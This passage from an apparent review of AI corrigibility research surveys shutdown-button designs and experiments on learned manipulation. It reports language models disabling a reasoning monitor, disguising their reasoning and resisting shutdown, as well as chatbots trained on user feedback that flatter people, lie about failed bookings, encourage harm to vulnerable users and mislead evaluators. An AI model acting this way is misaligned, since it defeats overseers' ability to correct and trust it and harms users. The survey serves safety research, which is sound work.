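| Disable the button, reject shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent leaves the button alone and accepts the order if it comes. Simply rewarding an agent for accepting updates works less well. In one of Hudson's gridworlds, an agent picked fruit and received a corrective update if it took unripe fruit under supervision. When the reward for being updated was large, the agent often ignored ripe fruit nearby and went to pick unripe fruit under supervision so that it would be updated.

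Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by changing only their instructions. The models had to write code that passed a set of tests, and they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it saw an intention to cheat. When the models had the plain goal and knew that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. They still cheated 92 per cent of the time, as the theory predicts, because the transformation changes only how an agent treats correction.

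For the same reason, a chatbot that gets more reward by manipulating its users would keep doing so after the transformation. Hudson relies on the original goal to keep people informed, and accepts that an agent may prevent a shutdown as an unintended side effect. The method also doesn't discourage an agent from blocking updates when it can do so without losing reward. And the option to refuse without penalty is a liability if training goes wrong, because an agent that had learned the original goal instead of the transformed one would have an ideal way to resist its overseer.

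### Having no preference about when to stop

Elliott Thornley's proposal grew out of a theorem about agents that can affect their own shutdown button. As Thorstad sets out the argument, the agent can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. Under some standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent that doesn't care about tampering with the button as such will prevent the press if it prefers what follows when nobody presses, and cause the press if it prefers what follows when someone does. The solution is for the agent to have no preference between the two outcomes.

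Thornley therefore wants agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent prefers one run to another only if both last equally long. Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. An agent that was indifferent between a short run that earns 3 and a long run that earns 10 would prefer a long run that earns 11 to the short run, because it prefers 11 to 10 when the lengths are equal. It would then give up a little reward to stay on. An agent that can't rank short runs against long ones has no such incentive, however much the long run earns.

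Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents in gridworlds to behave like this. The agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed the end of the game. Training rewarded them for picking each available game length equally often and for collecting as many coins as possible within the length they picked. They came close to the best possible score on both.

Thorstad thinks this achievement hides a heavy "safety tax", a loss of performance accepted for safety. If the short game offers one coin and the long one a hundred, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. The first agent still counts as perfectly useful because its score compares it only with agents that had the same amount of time. Thorstad likens this to reasoning that, whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you haven't paid your taxes. This reasoning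 leaves out that not paying makes jail more likely.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. A defender could add that extending the game is the right thing to do in the gridworld, whereas people fear a deployed agent that extends its own run against orders. That reply is partly persuasive, but it doesn't cover an agent that should recharge its battery or renew its server contract. Hudson separately worries that, when planning for a long run, such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as certain, so it may not be reliably corrigible.

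Thorstad also questions whether the theorem shows that anyone needs this remedy. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds in the street, but drops it when told to, and an agent that prefers to keep running may similarly prefer to stop once someone has asked it to. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will see a difference between honoring the request and ignoring it. Thornley anticipates part of this objection, arguing that it would be difficult to train agents to dislike tampering with buttons. Thorstad replies that designers need that training only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe after people had begged it not to, and that the theorem doesn't show that it would.

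The evidence on language models is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, all from 2025, found a way to continue between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to comply. Thorstad takes this as a sign that unclear instructions caused much of the behaviour, which is plausible.

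But the reply from conditional preferences has the same limits as the off-switch game. It works only if someone asks the agent to stop and the agent trusts that person. Thorstad sets manipulation aside, but an overseer whom the agent has manipulated into agreeing with it will not ask it to stop.

### Reasons to look after the overseer

Most of these designs address only the shutdown button or the reward channel, not other kinds of manipulation. The designs also differ in whether they give the agent any reason to keep its overseer informed.

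| Design | Manipulation that can still pay | Reason to keep the overseer informed |
|---|---|---|
| Utility or causal indifference | Any that helps the task by some route other than the shutdown request | None |
| Path-specific objective | Any that works through something the designers didn't mark as delicate | None, if knowledge and skill count as delicate |
| Counterfactual reward learning | Any that helps the agent pursue the reward it would have learned anyway | Only if that reward includes it |
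| Nayebi's ranked utilities | Silence and selective truth | Only if the task reward includes it |
| Corrigibility transformation | Any that helps the original goal | Only if the original goal includes it |
| Thornley's incomplete preferences | Any that earns more within a run of given length | Only if the goal includes it |

In *Corrigibility as Singular Target*, a 2024 series of essays, Max Harms argues that designers should make corrigibility the agent's only goal, instead of adding it to another goal as a constraint. The agent would aim to help its principal, the person it answers to, notice and fix its flaws, and it would carry out tasks because following instructions is part of that aim. With no other goal, it would have nothing to protect from correction. Harms also hopes that designers could recover from getting this goal slightly wrong, since an agent that mostly wants people to correct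 it would help them find the error.

An agent that counts any decline in its overseer's ability to correct it as a loss, even one it caused unintentionally, would have a positive reason to send the full report and let the overseer practise. None of the indifference methods gives an agent this reason. But the agent would also have a strong interest in the overseer's state of mind, which those methods were designed to remove. It might frighten people into constant vigilance, or decide that they would correct it better if they cared about different things. The design therefore works only if designers can specify the difference between making a person more capable and changing who they are, precisely enough for a machine to optimise.

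## Experiments on learned influence over people

Designers need to remove an incentive to influence people only if AI systems would act on it, which experiments can test. The results are easy to misread, because a system can change a person's answers, beliefs or preferences. If a reply gets a thumbs-up just because its tone is cheerful, only the person's answer has changed. If the reply convinces them of something, their beliefs have changed, but their preferences may not have. A changed preference would persist even if they knew all the facts. In the off-switch models, a misleading answer counts towards the error rate, e, while a new preference changes theta.

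Studies also differ in whether they show that an incentive shaped the system's behavior. To show this, researchers have to reward a system for people's reactions and find that the reward changed how it treats people. If people change after talking to a chatbot that has already been trained, the study shows an effect on them but not what caused the chatbot to behave as it did.

### Conversations that shift preferences

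Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to each write advice on three real people's dilemmas. Before advising on the second, participants either talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes or read a fixed text that drew on all three models. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending a decision or arguing for any value.

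In a questionnaire straight afterwards, the people who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, relative to their obligations to others, than the people who had read the text. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points, or about a third to a half of a standard deviation. By the next dilemma, which everyone faced without AI, the difference had shrunk almost to zero. Participants' ratings of their chatbot didn't predict whose priorities shifted.

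The shift fades so quickly that it hardly counts as a new set of values, but it would still be present if an overseer decided whether to approve a plan just after discussing it with the agent.

Some changes in preference last longer. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or with another participant. They then randomly assigned each person one of these partners for a five-minute text chat. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person.

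Most of this gap comes from the people who talked to a human. Judging from the group sizes, about 68 per cent of the AI group and 62 per cent of the human group had preferred the AI before the chat. Talking to the AI therefore raised the share who preferred it by only two or three points, while talking to a human stranger lowered that share by about 17.

A 28-day trial that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI is better evidence of a lasting change. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Participants' preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

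Even this may be a change of belief. In the five-minute experiments, people who talked to the AI rated its emotional support more than a point higher afterward than before. Those who had originally wanted a human ended up rating it about as highly as those who had wanted the AI did at the start. Like the person trying out a new software tool, they may have learned that an option was better than they thought, without changing what they want from a confidant.

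Repeated use also changes how people treat a chatbot. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied personalised models over several sessions. Participants in every group came to see the chatbot as more competent, felt closer to it and disclosed more about themselves. Because this happened in every group, personalisation can't explain it. The study doesn't establish whether closeness caused the disclosure, but disclosure matters for influence because a system can adapt to a person's weaknesses only if it has some information about them.

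Nobody trained these chatbots on the participants' reactions during the studies. All three therefore show effects on real people but no incentive.

### Agreement and belief

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people talked to one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. People who talked to the agreeable version were less inclined to act for others' benefit and more inclined to depend on the AI.

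This is again an effect, because the researchers instructed the chatbot to flatter. It is also hard to say how much of the difference flattery caused, because the other chatbot condemned whatever the user had done instead of responding neutrally. A weaker intention to make amends may not reflect a change in values either, since someone who now believes they did nothing wrong has no reason to apologise.

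People don't always prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a small study of novices solving problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot, participants found the less sycophantic one more engaging and thought it offered more alternative ideas and improved their work more. But some blamed themselves for the failings of the more sycophantic one. One thought they had done worse with it because they had asked uninformed questions, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. An overseer who takes the blame for a system's faults is unlikely to correct them.

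*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) tests whether warning people would help, using simulated users who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. The chatbot chooses replies that validate what the user seems to think. Even a user who suspects this and learns roughly how sycophantic the chatbot is can become confident of something false. If the chatbot flatters too much, the user soon notices and discounts what it says, so moderate flattery may be harder to resist. Similarly, the approval-seeking agent in the earlier example steered an overseer who knew its policy. The researchers built in the behaviour here too, so the simulation shows what flattery could do to beliefs but not that a system would learn to flatter.

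### Users who hand over their judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues looked for such effects in ordinary use by having language models classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They mostly measured potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows a person's values or what the person did next.

About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for instance because the AI confirmed a delusion. Severe cases of users handing moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI were rarer, but each kind occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development.

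When users ceded moral judgement, they almost always did so by asking whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and they rarely disputed the verdict. The classifiers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found signs that the user had adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations. In 0.018 per cent, they found signs that the user had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it.

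The study found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the method could detect only what users revealed within the same conversation, and people may not notice such a change in themselves. Still, the study documents users changing their beliefs and ceding decisions, but not changing their preferences.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had acted against their values got a lower share than average, probably because these users often expressed regret. A developer who trained a model directly on these ratings would reward it for misleading people as long as they didn't find out.

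However, developers usually train on the scores of a reward model, which learns to predict what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, sampled up to 32 replies to each, and picked the reply with the highest score. This barely changed the share of replies that took over the user's judgement. The incentive in the raw ratings apparently didn't carry over to this reward model, though the model didn't discourage the behaviour either.

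In the rated conversations, potential for distortion also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But the people who choose to leave ratings may have changed over that year, and the study can't separate the effect of that change from a change in the models.

### Training on hearts and thumbs

Meta tested the effects of training a chatbot on users' reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The reaction was the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply, which they do for only about one message in a thousand. The team trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving this prediction a different weight alongside helpfulness and safety in each. They randomly assigned real users to the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

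| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbots became more cheerful, ended conversations more often, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. People tend to give hearts when they sign off, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

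This experiment shows that an incentive affected real people's interactions with the model, since the versions differed only in how much training rewarded them for predicted hearts. Han and colleagues measured changes in replies and clicks, but didn't test whether anyone's beliefs or preferences changed. Some users may have liked the warmer tone, but the needless goodbyes suggest that the model also learned when people give hearts. The smaller increase is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 implies, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one user may have sent many.

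In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

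The episode isn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI gives no measurements of what happened to users. But user approval influenced both the training reward and the decision to launch. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it had liked it. A developer that picks whichever version users prefer creates some pressure towards flattery even if it doesn't train on user ratings.

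### A vulnerable two per cent

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the cleanest test of what this pressure can produce, but its users were simulated by other language models. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. They trained it on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

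There were four settings, and within a few rounds the chatbot learned harmful behaviour in each:

- **Therapy.** It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent.
- **Bookings.** When its booking tool failed, it claimed to have made the booking or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice.** It left out the drawbacks of a harmful act that the user was considering, which made the user more likely to go ahead.
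- **Politics.** It strongly agreed with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice and only 2 per cent reward encouragement to do harm. The background descriptions of these few suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained chatbot gave the majority sensible advice and encouraged the minority to do harm, and it still did so when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

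An example with invented numbers shows how little reward this takes. Suppose 98% of users like good advice and the other 2%, who are vulnerable, like encouragement. Each user gives 1 for the kind of reply they like and 0 for the other kind. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice averages 0.98, and one that encourages everyone averages 0.02. One that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the replies it likes averages 1. Its extra 0.02 over the chatbot that gives good advice comes entirely from harming the vulnerable users. Someone who checked 50 of its conversations at random would expect to find one bad one.

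Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the change. Adding safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to stop the behaviour but improved the test scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

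This is strong evidence of an incentive, because the models behaved far worse after training than before, and the reward came only from user feedback. It is weaker evidence about real people, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users would give such feedback. That assumption seems modest given the ratings in the Claude data.

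The simulations also provide little evidence about changing preferences, because the therapy users already wanted to do harm and the chatbot only had to go along with them. They don't test the theorem that long horizons favour influence either, because most conversations lasted one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

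### Evaluators who approve more wrong answers

Paid evaluators are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) nevertheless reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training made evaluators worse at their job. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training on a reward model's scores. The researchers hired 35 people to check answers to questions about long stories, with three minutes for each answer, and 10 students to check computer programs, with ten minutes for each program. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

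| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward specific to the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved their work more often. The question-answering models argued for wrong answers more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write.

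If the overall programming figures were used for e in the running example, the value of waiting for the overseer would fall from 2.87 to 1.43, so an agent that gets 2 by acting alone would stop deferring. The work had become harder to judge, but the evaluators hadn't lost any skill, unlike the overseers who rely too much on AI help. Their beliefs about particular answers changed, and there is no sign that they wanted anything different.

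In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found serious problems, which raise doubts about how ordinary this training was. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before passing them to the model. In roughly 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded good. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

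Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the general reward. They used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50. When they kept the newer model but put the missing-story problems back, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

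They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, retrain the programming model or test the other question-answering reward. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and Carroll co-authored the simulations that included a vulnerable minority. But they argue that Wen and colleagues' experiment can't show how strong that incentive is in normal training.

That objection seems right, but part of the original result still holds, because the human evaluators did approve more wrong answers. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct, and these models misled people far less. The experiment is evidence of what can happen when a reward model can't verify answers. An overseer who has to approve work they can't fully inspect may be in much the same position.

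### Changing answers while preferences stay fixed

A learning algorithm can infer the wrong values if it misjudges how people choose, as the program that misread short-sighted people did. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed people's answers, trying to make them fit the algorithm's assumption about human choice instead of correcting that assumption.

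Participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared short stretches of driving. Such stretches can be compared by partial return, the points earned within the stretch, or by regret, how far the driver's choices fell short of the best possible play.

Partial return and regret can rank routes differently. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from its destination, and its best option is to drive straight there. Three moves towards the destination earn −3, while three moves away from it that pick up a coin earn −2, so the detour has the higher partial return. But the detour leaves the vehicle thirteen moves away instead of seven, so it has a regret of 5, while the direct route has a regret of 0.

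In one experiment, participants saw either the partial return or the regret beside each stretch, and a control group saw neither. Participants' choices moved significantly towards the measure they saw, although nobody told them to use it. Teaching people to calculate a measure had a similar effect, with ten people in each group. Rewording the question helped in some cases.

The training carried over to another game for people who had learned to use partial return, but not for those who had learned to use regret, perhaps because the harder calculation had tired them. Closer agreement didn't always help the algorithm either. After people had learned to use partial return, the reward functions it inferred from their choices led to comparatively poor play.

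Every group within an experiment had the same scoring rules, so these studies distinguish a changed answer from a changed preference unusually well. They show that a number on the screen can change which option people say is better. They don't show a learned incentive to cause that change, because the researchers designed the interventions themselves. However, an agent that controls what its overseer sees could have the same effect.

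### The recommender simulations

Researchers studied learned influence in recommender systems before they studied it in chatbots. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users, for example by making them more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change users hidden if the system doesn't act on it. A change to the learning algorithm or the training procedure can reveal the incentive, even if the measure of success stays the same. A recommender that has left its users alone might therefore start to influence them after an apparently technical update.

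Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a media recommender that used Q-learning. This standard method estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. The recommender learned to make recommendations that changed its simulated users' preferences so that later recommendations would do better. They also argue that remedies for similar forms of tampering won't work for this kind.

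In the simulation, a system learned from its reward to change what someone prefers, which no system did in the studies of real people. But the programmers had written the rule for how preferences respond to recommendations. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm will exploit such a rule, but it doesn't show that real people's preferences follow one.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues tried to learn from users' behaviour how their preferences change, so that they could estimate a recommender's influence before it was deployed. They compared the estimated shifts with "safe shifts", such as preferences staying where they began or developing under random recommendations. Recommenders penalised for departing from these safe shifts stayed much closer to them than recommenders without the penalty. This was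 true both of recommenders that planned ahead and of those that considered only the next step.

The users in these tests were also simulated. The method could in principle work with data from real users, but it would need an assumption about how preferences lead to clicks, and nobody can observe the preferences to check it. Predicting people's next clicks accurately wouldn't show that the assumption is right, because clicks, like the choices between kidney patients, give little evidence of whether a preference has changed.
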